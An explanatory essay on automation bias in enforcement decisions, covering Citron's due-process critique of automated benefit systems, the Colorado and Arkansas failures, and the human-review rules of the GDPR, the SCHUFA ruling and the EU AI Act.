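# Automation bias in enforcement decisions: how officials and courts defer to automated outputs, and the remedies proposed

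## What automation bias is and where it enters an enforcement decision

Automation bias is the tendency of people who work with a computer system to follow its output instead of checking it, and so to make errors they would not have made without it. The idea comes from research on aviation and healthcare, which have relied on automated tools for decades. It now concerns lawyers because police forces, benefit agencies, tribunals and courts act on fraud flags, face matches and risk scores, usually with a person assigned to check them. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires the makers of high-risk systems to help the people who oversee those systems stay aware of it. This appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*).

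Scholars disagree about how serious the consequences of automation bias are. Some hold that deference to computers leaves an accused person with a hearing in name only. Others expect well-drafted law to make human review effective, while some doubt that any human review can be relied on so heavily. Still others think judges defer too little, because they ignore sound risk scores more often than they follow bad ones.

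### From the flag to the courtroom

Suppose a benefit agency's computer compares the income a claimant declared with the wages her employer reported, and flags her as overpaid by $3,000. The official who opens the file can get the payslips, call the employer or ask the claimant, or he can press "confirm". If he confirms without checking anything himself, he defers to the flag.

The agency then writes to the claimant. Citron (2008) explains in *Technological Due Process*, a law review article on automated government in the United States, that a proper notice sets out the issues, the evidence and how the agency reaches its decision. She found that notices of computer-made decisions often gave few reasons, and that some people whom a system had wrongly listed as owing child support never received a notice. A claimant who gets a bare demand for $3,000 may simply pay it because she assumes the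 government calculated it correctly. A federal appeals court recognised this tendency in 1974, in *Vargas v. Trainor*, when it ruled against benefit-cut notices that gave no reasons. The claimant can therefore defer to the automated output too, and if she does, the case ends without anyone checking her payslips.

If she contests the debt, a second official may look at the file and see both the flag and a colleague's confirmation of it. A hearing officer later sees the flag, the confirmation and the outcome of the internal review. If nobody has opened the payroll record, the flag is the only reason to believe in the debt, though the file appears to contain three. The file still has no corroboration, meaning supporting evidence that somebody obtained independently of the output. A court on appeal will usually give weight to the hearing officer's findings of fact, so a judge can end up deferring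 to an automated output she has never seen.

Not every case runs in this order. A police officer may arrest a suspect on a face match before the suspect has heard of it, and a judge at a bail hearing may have the risk score from the start. In a fully automated system, no official is involved at the first step and the output takes effect by itself. Citron gives the example of a program that compares school rolls with benefit rolls and enrols the matching children in free school lunches. Automation bias cannot occur at that step because nobody is making a decision, but it can occur when a hearing officer later reviews the result.

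In a mixed system, a person must review or confirm the output before it takes effect. When Citron wrote, computers recommended eligibility decisions in the benefit systems of Colorado, Texas, California and Florida, and eligibility workers issued them. She also calls a system mixed if it decides without human review but allows an appeal afterwards, such as a Medicaid payment program that pays a doctor for ten of twelve services without checking whether an exception covers the other two. With a program like that, a person checks the decision only if somebody complains.

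### Three kinds of output

What an official would have to do to check an output depends on what kind of output it is.

An allegation of fact, such as "this person owes money", is in principle the easiest to check, since a payslip or a bank statement may settle it. But such an allegation usually applies a rule to a record, and either can be wrong. For a time, Colorado's benefits system did not count phone bills as a household expense when it calculated food stamps, contrary to federal regulations. An official who compared the household's papers with the file could have found every figure correct even though the result was wrong.

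An identification is a statement such as "this is the suspect" or "this is the man on the list". The American "No Fly" program compared travellers' names with a database. When it produced a match, an airline employee or a federal official decided whether to pass the name on to the Terrorist Screening Center, whose staff judged whether the traveller was a threat. To check an identification properly, a reviewer needs evidence other than the resemblance that produced it, such as a date of birth or proof that the person was elsewhere, because comparing the same two names or photographs again adds little.

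A prediction ("this defendant may reoffend") is neither true nor false when the official has to act on it. Citron describes a terrorism-risk score for international travellers, which the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged in 2006. The department planned to keep each score for fifteen years, and travellers couldn't see their scores or the reasons for them. A reviewer can check whether the inputs to such a score are correct and whether it leaves out something important, but not whether the predicted event will happen. Acting on the prediction may also prevent anyone from finding out, since a defendant whom a judge detains as likely to reoffend has no chance to show that he wouldn't have.

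Real systems combine these. The Federal Parent Locator Service compares child-support orders with a national database of new employees. It has to identify a person before anyone can allege that he owes money, and his payment history is irrelevant if it has identified the wrong man.

### Automation bias and its neighbours

The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues define automation bias as the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This is the standard scientific definition, quoted here from *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring. Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the person acts on a wrong output despite available evidence against it, as when the official demands the $3,000 even though the correct payslip is in the file. In an error of omission, the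 person misses a problem and fails to act because the system did not alert them (Green, 2021, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*).

Omissions can hurt the citizen just as easily as they can help. A fraud may slip through because the program didn't flag it. But if the program doesn't prompt the official to ask about a hardship exemption, the official may never ask, and the family loses money that the law allows it.

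An official defers to an automated output whenever he acts on it without an independent check, and this deference becomes automation bias only when it adds errors. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, and the AI Act's phrase, a tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying", covers both. The distinction makes it possible to ask whether a given habit of deference does any harm.

Complacency is a drop in attention. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, finds that it occurs when a person handles several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. For example, an investigator with eighty open files might stop looking at the payroll records attached to each flag. As long as the flags are right, this causes no errors, and neither she nor anyone else notices.

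The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, in which a person rejects automated advice that is better than their own judgment. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give an example in *What is Human in Judgment*, a study of military cadets. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew disregarded it. They also point out that someone free of automation bias need not be averse to algorithms, and may instead be good at telling when to use them. But a measure against one failing can cause the other. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that officials who have learned to fear automation bias may start to discount sound outputs, to the detriment of the people those outputs concern.

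Selective adherence means following automated advice more readily when it fits a stereotype or a prior belief. An investigator might confirm flags against claimants with foreign names without checking them, but go through the payslips for everyone else. She could look like a careful reviewer across all her files, so the bias is easy to miss in an office's overall statistics.

### Following a computer without bias

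Following an accurate system is often the right thing to do. If payroll matches are correct 98 times in 100 and an official working from the paper file is right 90 times, an official who overrules the computer on a hunch will mostly replace correct answers with wrong ones. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a systematic review centred on healthcare, notes that most research finds clinicians perform better overall with decision support, even though the support introduces errors of its own. Kahn and colleagues accordingly judge over-reliance against what the accuracy of the technology and the importance of the task warrant. But the agency employs the reviewer to catch the two wrong matches in 100, and a good average does little for a claimant whose match is wrong and who has brought payslips to show it.

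People also confirm outputs they don't trust. In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative applying on a child's behalf, contrary to state law. Because the form was the only way to apply, eligibility workers could not overrule what amounted to a denial. Federal law requires state agencies to take expedited action on child-support matches, regardless of what the clerk who receives one thinks of it. Citron reports that workers in Colorado typed in fictitious data to get around the benefits system's mistakes while they waited for programmers to fix them.

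Less dramatic pressures have the same effect. An official who never learned the income rules can't see that a calculation has misapplied them. Officials will also confirm many outputs if their supervisor counts closed files and an override needs a written justification while a confirmation needs only a click. Laux and Ruschemeier reasonably list workload and training among the causes of automation bias itself, since a tired official may well trust the output more. But a tired official may also distrust the output and have no time to act on that doubt. The two cases look identical from outside but need different remedies. A course on cognitive bias might help the official who trusts the output too much, but it would not help the one who already distrusts it and needs fewer files or the authority to override it.

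### Why agreement rates cannot show bias

The easiest figure to obtain is how often reviewers agree with the system, but a high rate does not necessarily mean that they are rubber-stamping its outputs.

Suppose an agency's system produces 1,000 flags, of which 800 are right and 200 are wrong. Reviewers confirm 760 of the right flags and 140 of the wrong ones, so they agree with the system 90% of the time. Suppose also that, without the flags, the same reviewers would have wrongly acted on 40 of the 200 innocent files. The flags then added 100 errors (140 minus 40), which are due to automation bias. The other 40 are ordinary mistakes that the reviewers would have made without the flags.

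A second agency has a better system, with 900 correct flags and 100 incorrect ones. Its reviewers confirm every correct flag and reject every incorrect one.

| | First agency | Second agency |
|---|---|---|
| Right flags | 800 | 900 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 100 |
| Right flags that reviewers confirm | 760 | 900 |
| Wrong flags that reviewers confirm | 140 | 0 |
| Agreement with the system | 90% | 90% |

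Agreement is again 90%, but this time the review is perfect. The first agency's reviewers would also reach 90% if they ignored the files and overrode one flag in ten at random. They could then expect to confirm about 720 correct flags and 180 wrong ones. A lower agreement rate would not show that the review was any better, since people can also reject outputs without thinking.

Whether the first agency should switch its system off depends on the 800 correct flags as well as the 100 added errors. If reviewers without flags would have found only 600 of those debts, the system added 160 correct decisions along with the 100 wrong ones, and the agency has to decide how many real debts it must find to justify one false demand. Green gives a related warning that automation may change the kinds of error people make without reducing the total.

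To detect automation bias, researchers need to know which outputs were wrong and what the reviewer would have decided without them. Experimenters can learn both by giving some participants no computer help, as in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, where correct alerts cut prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect ones raised them by 86.6%. They can also record a person's judgment, show the advice, and then let the person reconsider, as Kahn and colleagues did. The measure that fits this second design is the number of cases in which a wrong output overturned a correct judgment. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on pathology, takes this measure from the review by Goddard and colleagues.

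Agencies seldom have an official's earlier judgment to compare with the final decision, because officials usually see the flag first, and the truth of a disputed debt may never come out. Laux and Ruschemeier add that a single decision will rarely prove bias, and that re-enacting a review as an experiment would usually cost too much. They see a deeper difficulty in legal proceedings, where the only way to test whether one procedure reached the correct result is to use another procedure. They expect courts to rely on experts who examine the conditions of the review, including the time stamps on decisions. If an official confirmed a flag four seconds after opening the file, that is good evidence that he deferred to it without checking anything. Whether he also made an error he would otherwise have avoided depends on whether the flag was correct and what he would have decided from the file alone.

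## Citron's case that deference empties the hearing

Under the US Constitution, a government agency may not take away a person's liberty or property without due process of law. This usually means telling the person what the agency intends to do and giving them a chance to be heard. Citron, then a law professor at the University of Maryland, argued in 2008 that automation had weakened both protections. She begins with mixed systems, in which an official checks the automated output. She thinks the official will usually adopt the suggested answer as his own, so she sees "little meaningful difference" between a mixed system and a fully automated one.

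Citron bases her account of automation bias on research in engineering and aviation, which found that people regard automated systems as resistant to error and may rely on them even when they suspect a malfunction. She expects this reliance to grow as benefit rules become more intricate, because officials who see themselves as data processors will stop learning the rules and eventually lose the ability to check the systems. She allows that programs that don't suggest an answer may be different, though the way they frame questions can still mislead officials.

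### Errors that survived review

Her main example is the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 after a pilot of only twenty days in a few counties. State programmers had translated the rules for Medicaid, food stamps and welfare payments into code, and a contractor built the software that applied them. Citron counts more than 900 incorrect rules between September 2004 and April 2007. One imposed income and asset limits on Medicaid patients with breast or cervical cancer, although no law authorised such limits. Another refused Medicaid to pregnant women because they were not in an "approved facility". Some mistakes favoured claimants, such as a rule that gave food stamps to college students who did not work the required twenty hours a week.

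According to Citron, the system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and benefit calculations. Colorado's error rate for food stamps was about 2.93% before the launch and 7.42% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.48%. Eligibility workers reviewed and finalised the computer's decisions throughout.

Workers also made the final decisions in Texas and California. Auditors of the Texas Integrated Eligibility Redesign System (TIERS) reported in 2007 that it gave the wrong answer in four of six food stamp test cases. Six cases are enough to show a serious problem, but too few to estimate how often real applicants got a wrong decision. In California, a class action alleged that the state's system had cancelled Medicaid for more than 5,000 people because they had not gone through an annual reassessment, which neither federal nor state law required.

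The child support locator sometimes identified the wrong person, often someone with the same or a similar name. One man it matched to a $206,000 debt needed a lawyer and more than two months to persuade a California district attorney's office of the mistake. Citron suggests that officials' faith in the computer may explain such delays. Many people never contested the claims against them. According to a newspaper report she cites, over 70% of paternity findings in Los Angeles County were default judgments, meaning that the alleged father had not responded, and more than a fifth of those defaults involved innocent people.

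The "No Fly" program sent tens of thousands of matches to the Terrorist Screening Center between 2003 and January 2006, and over half were misidentifications. An airline pilot told a Senate committee that officials had detained him about eighty times in one year. An Army major who shared a name with a convicted bomb plotter was questioned more than fifteen times, although he repeatedly applied to clear his name. Citron also writes that the program reportedly mislabelled about 1,500 travellers a week as terrorists. Her source counted people who applied for redress because they believed the government had listed them by mistake, so the figure does not measure confirmed errors.

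### What the claimant faces at the hearing

Citron imagines a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who receives food stamps and loses her apartment. She stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the street. Federal law counts people as homeless while they stay temporarily in someone else's home, for up to ninety days, and homeless people can qualify for a larger food stamp allotment. An eligibility worker picks the woman's living situation from a list on the screen. The worker must also enter whether she is a "beggar", a question that no federal or state policy called for. The system classifies her as not homeless, and the worker accepts that result.

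There are at least three possible reasons for this result. The worker may have misunderstood the stay with the sister, the program may wrongly exclude anyone who stays with relatives, or the answer about begging may have counted against the woman. Neither she nor the worker can find out which reason is correct, because the Colorado system kept no audit trail. The notices were little help either. One family received seventy-one conflicting notices about its Medicaid benefits in six months.

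The woman can still ask for a hearing. Since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970, people who stand to lose benefits such as Medicaid have had the right to present evidence and cross-examine witnesses before an impartial decision-maker. But Citron argues that a hearing officer who trusts computers will be less open to the woman's arguments, especially if she can't reconstruct the full, correct calculation. She can't have the officer removed for trusting computers, since courts usually find an adjudicator biased only if he has a personal connection with the parties or a stake in the outcome.

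An appeal to a judge may not help much. The system kept no record of what the woman told the worker, so nobody can review the facts behind the decision, and the judge cannot see the rule that the program applied. Citron thinks courts should give no deference to a rule that programmers created by accident. She expects that in practice such rules will get more deference than judges gave at the time to an agency's considered reading of a statute, because the rules are so hard to find.

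One objection is that coding mistakes are accidents, for which people can sue for damages afterwards. In *Parratt v. Taylor* (1981), prison guards negligently lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by mail, and the Supreme Court held that a state cannot hold a hearing before an accident it could not foresee. Citron argues that software errors are more like the error in *Zinermon v. Burch* (1990), in which a mental hospital admitted a man as a voluntary patient although he could not give informed consent. The Court found a violation because officials could have foreseen that some patients would be incapable of consenting, and Citron considers software errors just as foreseeable. Her argument is persuasive for a system with a record like Colorado's, but harder to apply to the first error of a well-tested system.

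### Who pays for the expert

The woman's best chance might be an expert witness who could read the program and explain what it had done. Whether she is entitled to one depends on *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court decision of 1976 that tells courts how much procedure a person is owed. A court weighs three factors:

- the value of what the person stands to lose;
- the probable benefit of the extra procedure, mainly in avoiding wrong decisions;
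- the government's interests, including what the procedure would cost.

Suppose an expert would cost $50,000, the claimant stands to lose $3,000, and the expert has a one in five chance of finding a fault that wins her case. The expected benefit to her is a fifth of $3,000, or $600, so a court that looks only at her case will refuse to provide the expert.

Now suppose that the same fault, if it exists, would cost 1,000 claimants $3,000 each. The expected benefit is then $600,000, while the cost is still $50,000, because the expert has to find the fault only once and the programmers can correct it for everyone. In general, the expert is worth paying for if

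*p* × *N* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of finding a decisive fault, *N* the number of people it affects, *L* the loss to each and *C* the expert's fee. With these figures, the expert is worth the money once the fault affects 84 people.

Citron argues that *Mathews* assumes the cost of a procedure rises with the number of cases. In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), nine students who faced short suspensions from school had no right to a full hearing. Hearings for nine students would have been cheap, but every student suspended in future would have needed one as well, so looking at one case at a time did little to distort the comparison of costs and benefits. For software, the main cost is fixed and the benefits keep accumulating. A judge who counts the whole cost but only one claimant's share of the benefit will almost always refuse the expert.

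This argument would hold even if no hearing officer had automation bias. But it assumes that the agency will act on what the expert finds, and Colorado took about two years to correct the rule on cancer patients even though newspapers had reported the problem. A court also has to decide whether to admit the expert before anyone knows if there is a fault or how many people it affects. If the mistake turns out to be a worker's typing error, the expert's work will benefit nobody else.

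Citron expects travellers who challenge the "No Fly" program to lose under *Mathews*, because judges will give great weight to the government's interest in preventing terrorism. She mentions a proposal for an independent board with security clearance to examine both the innocent people the program stopped and the dangerous ones it missed. She thinks the cost of a thorough review could defeat the proposal too.

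### Citron's remedies

Some of Citron's remedies would help a claimant to contest a decision, and others are meant to catch faulty rules before they affect anyone.

Citron considers an audit trail the minimum remedy. It would record the rule behind each small step towards an output, the facts used, and who entered and assessed those facts. With such a record, an agency could tell the woman in Citron's example that it had refused her homeless status because of the fortnight at her sister's, and she could cite the ninety-day limit in reply. The hearing officer could also follow the steps, which Citron hopes would make him question particular findings instead of accepting the whole result. The designers of the Colorado and Texas systems could have included audit trails but chose not to. Because contractors can save money by leaving them out, Citron wants the law to require them, and she cites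 Australia as a country that had already accepted the principle.

Citron proposes that agencies counter the presumption that the computer is right by telling hearing officers plainly that automated systems make mistakes and training them about automation bias. She cites research on flight crews to support the claim that people with this training examine a system's suggestions more closely. Officers would also have to explain in detail how far they relied on an output, naming the computer-generated facts and legal findings they used. An officer who has to write that he accepts a wage figure because the system lists it may notice that the claimant's payslip shows a different one. Citron compares both measures to the warnings a judge gives a jury. They leave the output in evidence, and nobody has to investigate what a particular officer was thinking. Experiments would be needed to show whether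 they work on hearing officers.

She would also revise the *Mathews* test so that courts count the benefit to everyone whose case the program will decide. Her example is a child whose Medicaid stops abruptly. If the system kept no audit trail and the hearing officer probably trusts it, perhaps only an expert could show that the program is wrong. A court could admit the expert because correcting the fault might prevent errors in thousands of other cases.

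Better testing would prevent some of these disputes. Independent policy experts would write varied hypothetical cases, each with the answer the law requires, and the agency would run them through the system before launch, during implementation and whenever a policy changed. A test case involving a cancer patient with an income above the unauthorised limit would have exposed the Colorado rule before it affected real patients. Federal purchasing rules could stop a state from accepting a system that failed the tests. Citron suggests that agencies might keep the test details confidential so that contractors can't write code that passes the tests but fails elsewhere. She accepts that no set of tests can cover every case.

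Her proposals for open code and review boards respond to a wider complaint, that programmers who change a rule while coding it make new policy without public comment. American agencies normally have to publish a new rule in draft and invite comments on it. If contractors had to publish their source code, outsiders could look for such changes. Few claimants can read code, but groups that represent them could hire someone who can. Texas had refused a request for the data model behind TIERS, and its attorney general agreed that releasing it would expose confidential client information. Citron replies that the code containing the rules holds no client information. She accepts that public safety may justify keeping the "No Fly" code secret. Review boards would let the public and affected groups comment on a system's design and testing. Her model is Denver's Welfare Reform Board, whose members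 included welfare recipients, business representatives and service providers.

Finally, Citron argues that agencies should not automate decisions that call for discretion. A program can apply a rule, such as a speed limit of fifty miles an hour, but a person has to judge whether a driver met a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. Citron would keep automation away from laws that say an official "may" do something, that let people plead extenuating circumstances, or that use terms too vague to settle in advance. Software could still list the factors an official should consider and require her to enter reasons. If it lists factors without recommending a result, the official has nothing to defer to, and this is the kind of mixed system that Citron excepted from her argument that people add little.

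Citron prefers automation to human discretion where consistency matters more than tailoring a decision to the person, and where human bias is a greater risk than automation bias. She acknowledges that a prejudiced official will harm the same group repeatedly, while coding errors are more likely to hurt some people and help others. To apply her test, an agency would need to know how large each bias is in its own office, but she doesn't offer a way to measure them.

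### Other explanations for the errors

Citron infers deference from how many errors survived the workers' review. But errors can also survive because reviewers cannot see them, have no power to correct them or have no time to look.

Citron's direct evidence that people trust computers too much comes from work on human factors and aviation, an Australian ombudsman's speech, and an article in a magazine for government managers. She cites no study that observed eligibility workers or hearing officers, and she describes no hearing in which an officer sided with a wrong output against good evidence. She hedges accordingly, saying that a hearing officer "may" be influenced and that officers "likely" have a bias for computers.

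Citron's account of Colorado often suggests something other than trust in the system. It showed users "Eligibility Denied" without a reason, such as income or living arrangements. A worker who reviewed a cancer patient's case could have caught the mistake only if she already knew the correct rule and suspected that the program contained a different one. The workers who typed in fictitious data evidently distrusted the system. Officials eventually published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its problems, which they would hardly have needed if the staff had believed its outputs.

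Workload is another possible explanation. Florida cut the staff of its benefits department by 43% after automating, and Texas expected its system to let it cut 60% of its eligibility workers within two years. Workers may also have made some of the errors themselves. A state audit found at least one error in 72% of the Colorado food stamp applications it sampled and 41% of the Medicaid cases, but Citron doesn't say how many errors came from faulty rules and how many from data entry mistakes.

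The figure of 900 incorrect rules also has limits. Citron asked the state for the system's rule tables and the accompanying notes, but received only records of corrections. She could therefore count only the faults that somebody had found and fixed over two and a half years. Her figure leaves out any that nobody noticed, and it doesn't show how many were in force at the same time. Above all, it measures the quality of the software. Judging the reviewers would require knowing how many wrong outputs they stopped, and the article has no figure for that. The rise in the food stamp error rate shows that the new system and its reviewers together did worse than the arrangement they replaced, but not which of the two was at fault.

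The "No Fly" figures could even weaken Citron's case. She doesn't say who discovered that over half of the matches were misidentifications. If the staff of the Terrorist Screening Center did, then human reviewers rejected most of the matches the program sent them. The passengers may already have missed their flights by then, but preventing that requires a faster review or a better matching program rather than training reviewers to be more sceptical.

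Citron's remedies depend to different degrees on her claim that officials trust computers too much. Training about automation bias is useful only if that claim is true. Audit trails and independent tests would have helped in Colorado whatever the workers thought of the system, and a claimant who doesn't know the reason for a decision is at a disadvantage even before the most sceptical hearing officer. Her claim that mixed systems hardly differ from automated ones most needs better evidence. The reviewers in her examples had neither an explanation of the output nor an easy way to change it, so the examples are weak evidence of how reviewers with both would behave.

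### From benefits to scores

Citron's 2008 proposal was about government. In *The Scored Society*, Citron and Pasquale (2014) applied the same tradition of due process to scores that rate people, mainly credit scores. They want regulators to test scoring systems for fairness and accuracy, and people to have a real opportunity to challenge decisions based on scores that misjudge them. Like the 2008 proposal, the paper relies on audit trails to guarantee notice.

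Scores are harder to check than benefit decisions. When Colorado's program refused Medicaid to a pregnant woman, a lawyer could compare the result with a federal regulation. *The Scored Society* gives the hypothetical case of a lender whose model treats efforts to save money as a sign of financial distress, so that a customer who buys generic products may pay more interest. No regulation sets the correct weight for those purchases, so an independent expert can't write a test case with the legally correct answer, as Citron had proposed for benefits. The expert would have to examine how the scores treat large numbers of people. Companies also guard their scoring methods as trade secrets.

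Crawford and Schultz (2014), in *Big Data and Due Process*, likewise turned to private companies. Their best-known example is the retailer Target, which inferred from a customer's purchases that she was pregnant. Target had never collected that fact, so privacy law did not require it to notify her or ask her consent. Crawford and Schultz propose a right to "procedural data due process", which would let people review and contest how companies use their data to judge them. The constitutional guarantee of due process restrains only government, so they argue by analogy, and the right would need new regulation. They also recognise that people seldom know about such judgments, and someone who never sees a loan offer has no decision to appeal. Automation bias plays little part in their argument, because often no official is reviewing anything.

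Courts have sometimes been satisfied with less than Citron wanted. *How to Argue with an Algorithm* (Washington, 2017) discusses *State v. Loomis*, in which the defence objected to a risk score at sentencing because nobody could verify its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider such scores because the defendant had access to the assessment and could challenge it. By Citron's reasoning, that opportunity is of little use to a defendant who can't find out how the program arrived at the score. The EU's AI Act is closer to her training remedy, although the Act puts the duty on the makers of a system and Citron put it on the agencies that use one.

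### Whether agencies should automate at all

By 2021 Citron had come to think the debate, including her own part in it, was too narrow. Scholars had been asking how to restore the protections people had before automation. In *The Automated Administrative State*, Calo and Citron (2021) ask instead why agencies should keep their powers if they hand decisions to software they don't understand. The usual justification for those powers is that legislatures lack the knowledge to govern a complex society in detail, so they delegate to agencies that have expertise and can respond flexibly. An agency that automates in this way gives up that expertise and flexibility.

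Calo and Citron's leading example is from Arkansas. Until 2016, nurses visited disabled residents at home to assess how much care they needed. The state's Department of Human Services replaced these assessments with an algorithm to save money. The algorithm cut an amputee's care because he had no "foot problems", and some severely disabled people spent hours without access to food, medicine or a toilet. In court, officials admitted that they did not know how the system worked. They and their contractors had missed errors that the claimants' side found, and conceded that they often lacked the expertise to find them. A court ordered the department to stop using the system. Calo and Citron report that New York officials were still using the same algorithm, and that Idaho faced a lawsuit over a similar tool.

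They don't want agencies to give up technology, but they recommend that an agency adopt a tool only if it strengthens the expertise and flexibility that justify the agency's existence. This condition is more demanding than the one Citron set in 2008. The Arkansas system could give every claimant a full list of reasons through an audit trail and still fail this condition if nobody in the department could tell whether the reasons made sense.

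Calo and Citron cited a survey that found 64 federal agencies, 45% of those it covered, were already planning, testing or using artificial intelligence. A 2019 executive order had encouraged them to do so.

The later article adds little evidence about deference itself. Calo and Citron repeat that judicial review had limited value because people tend to defer to computers, but they cite Citron's 2008 article for this. The Arkansas case is in some ways a counterexample. Officials there missed the errors because they didn't understand the system, and cross-examination revealed this. The case therefore supports Citron's view that claimants need someone who can question the people behind a program. It also shows that a court will listen when claimants have such a person, though the disabled residents needed lawyers and a lawsuit, and most people who dispute a benefit decision have neither.

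## The case that law can make human review meaningful

The eligibility workers in Colorado could not see why the computer had refused someone, and they often had no proper way to change the result. Supporters of human review can accept Citron's account of those workers but reject her conclusion that a reviewer makes little difference. They argue that a law can require agencies to give reviewers information, time and authority, and can treat a decision as automated when a reviewer has no real influence on it. The European Union has the most detailed rules of this kind, and the United Kingdom and the US federal government have their own.

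### Why a person should decide

The benefit agency may have flagged the claimant as overpaid by $3,000 because her employer reported a December bonus as January wages, or reported a shift she never worked. The program compares two records, neither of which contains the reason they differ. An official might learn the reason in a five-minute phone call to her. A more accurate program would make such calls less common, but it still couldn't use a fact that nobody had entered.

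Suppose she does owe the money but spent it on a funeral, and the law lets officials waive a debt for hardship. A program could apply a fixed list of hardships, but legislatures often leave waivers to an official's discretion because they can't list every hardship in advance. Citron herself would keep automation out of such decisions.

Someone should also have to answer for the decision. A lawyer can ask the official who signed the demand what she looked at and why she rejected the claimant's account. If no person made the decision, the agency can blame the contractor's code and the contractor can blame the agency's instructions. This argument works only if the official had real control over the result, because otherwise her signature makes her responsible for a choice she did not make.

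The last argument for human review is the right to be heard, which doesn't depend on whether people are more accurate than computers. Someone about to lose income over a debt has a right to put her side to a person who can change the outcome, so talking to a clerk who can't cancel the debt is not enough.

An agency could do all this without having a person check every output. It could let uncontested flags take effect and give a proper human review to everyone who objects. But reviewing flags only on request would miss the mistaken ones where people pay without objecting.

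### When a score is already the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to process the personal data. For the $3,000 flag, that would normally be the benefit agency.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on the person. Such a decision is unlawful unless it is necessary for a contract, the person has explicitly consented, or EU or national law authorises it. A benefit agency will usually need authorisation by law. The GDPR's preamble expressly mentions fraud and tax-evasion monitoring as purposes for which a law may allow automated decisions.

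Such a law must contain safeguards that at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and challenge the decision. A country can therefore let a computer issue the $3,000 demand by itself, as long as the claimant can then take her case to a person.

An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve each output, so that the decision no longer rests "solely" on automation. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), considered a related question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a dispute about credit scores. The judgment is better known as the SCHUFA ruling, after the German company that produced the score.

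A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, decided whether to enter into contracts. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to an administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

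The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. As for the effect on the applicant, the Wiesbaden court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the logic of its score, and the bank generally would not have the information to do so. Treating the score itself as a decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which has that information.

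Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, pointed out that the ruling rests on a finding of fact about how banks used the scores. Other claimants will need similar evidence. A high rate of agreement between an agency's reviewers and its flags is ambiguous, because the reviewers may have phoned employers to confirm the overpayments or may have had only the flags to go on. Evidence of what the reviewers relied on is therefore better.

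This is easier to prove than automation bias, because the claimant does not have to show that the flag was wrong or what the official would have decided without it. But SCHUFA concerned two separate organisations, one of which could not explain the other's score. An agency that produces its own flags can explain them, so a court may see less need to treat the flag as a separate decision.

### Police data

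Directive (EU) 2016/680, rather than the GDPR, applies when police and other authorities process personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. Article 11 requires each member state to ban decisions based solely on automated processing if they have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect that person. A state may authorise exceptions by law if it provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. Article 11 makes no exception for consent, which is sensible because a suspect can hardly refuse freely.

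The ban is therefore most useful against an arrest or a travel restriction that follows directly from a match. If a detective reviews a face match before the arrest, the police can argue that the decision was not solely automated. A defence lawyer could respond with the reasoning in SCHUFA, because the ban's wording is similar to the GDPR's. But the CJEU was interpreting the GDPR in a case about lending, so the ruling does not settle how much an officer must do with a match.

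### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

The GDPR and the police directive regulate how an organisation reaches a decision about a person, while the AI Act's rules start earlier, with the design of the system. The Act sorts AI systems by risk, and most of its duties apply to high-risk ones, including those for listed uses in law enforcement, migration, the courts and public benefits. It divides responsibility for human oversight between the "provider", usually the company that develops the system, and the "deployer", the agency or firm that uses it.

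The European Commission's *Article 14*, an official online text that includes the amendments of July 2026, sets out the provider's duties. The Commission's *Article 26* sets out the deployer's main duties. For a benefit agency that buys a fraud-detection system, the two provisions work together roughly as follows.

| Matter | The provider must | The agency must |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Enable reviewers to understand the system's limits and interpret its outputs | Choose reviewers with the necessary competence and training |
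| Automation bias | Enable reviewers to remain aware of it | Article 26 does not mention it |
| Overrides | Enable reviewers to disregard, override or reverse an output, or stop the system | Give reviewers the necessary authority and support |
| Working arrangements | Build in oversight measures, or identify measures for the agency to carry out | Use the system according to its instructions |

The provider owes its duties only "as appropriate and proportionate", so how much a particular system needs is open to argument. *Article 26* also leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it carries out the provider's measures. An agency could give a reviewer full authority to override a flag and still assign her so many files that she rarely has time to find a reason to use it.

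An additional rule applies to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer would catch 80% of wrong matches. If their errors are independent, both will miss 4% of wrong matches (0.2 × 0.2). If the second reviewer copies the first, 20% will get through. The second check is therefore much less useful if the second reviewer sees the first one's confirmation before looking at the photographs. Even reviewers who work separately may make the same mistake when two faces look misleadingly alike.

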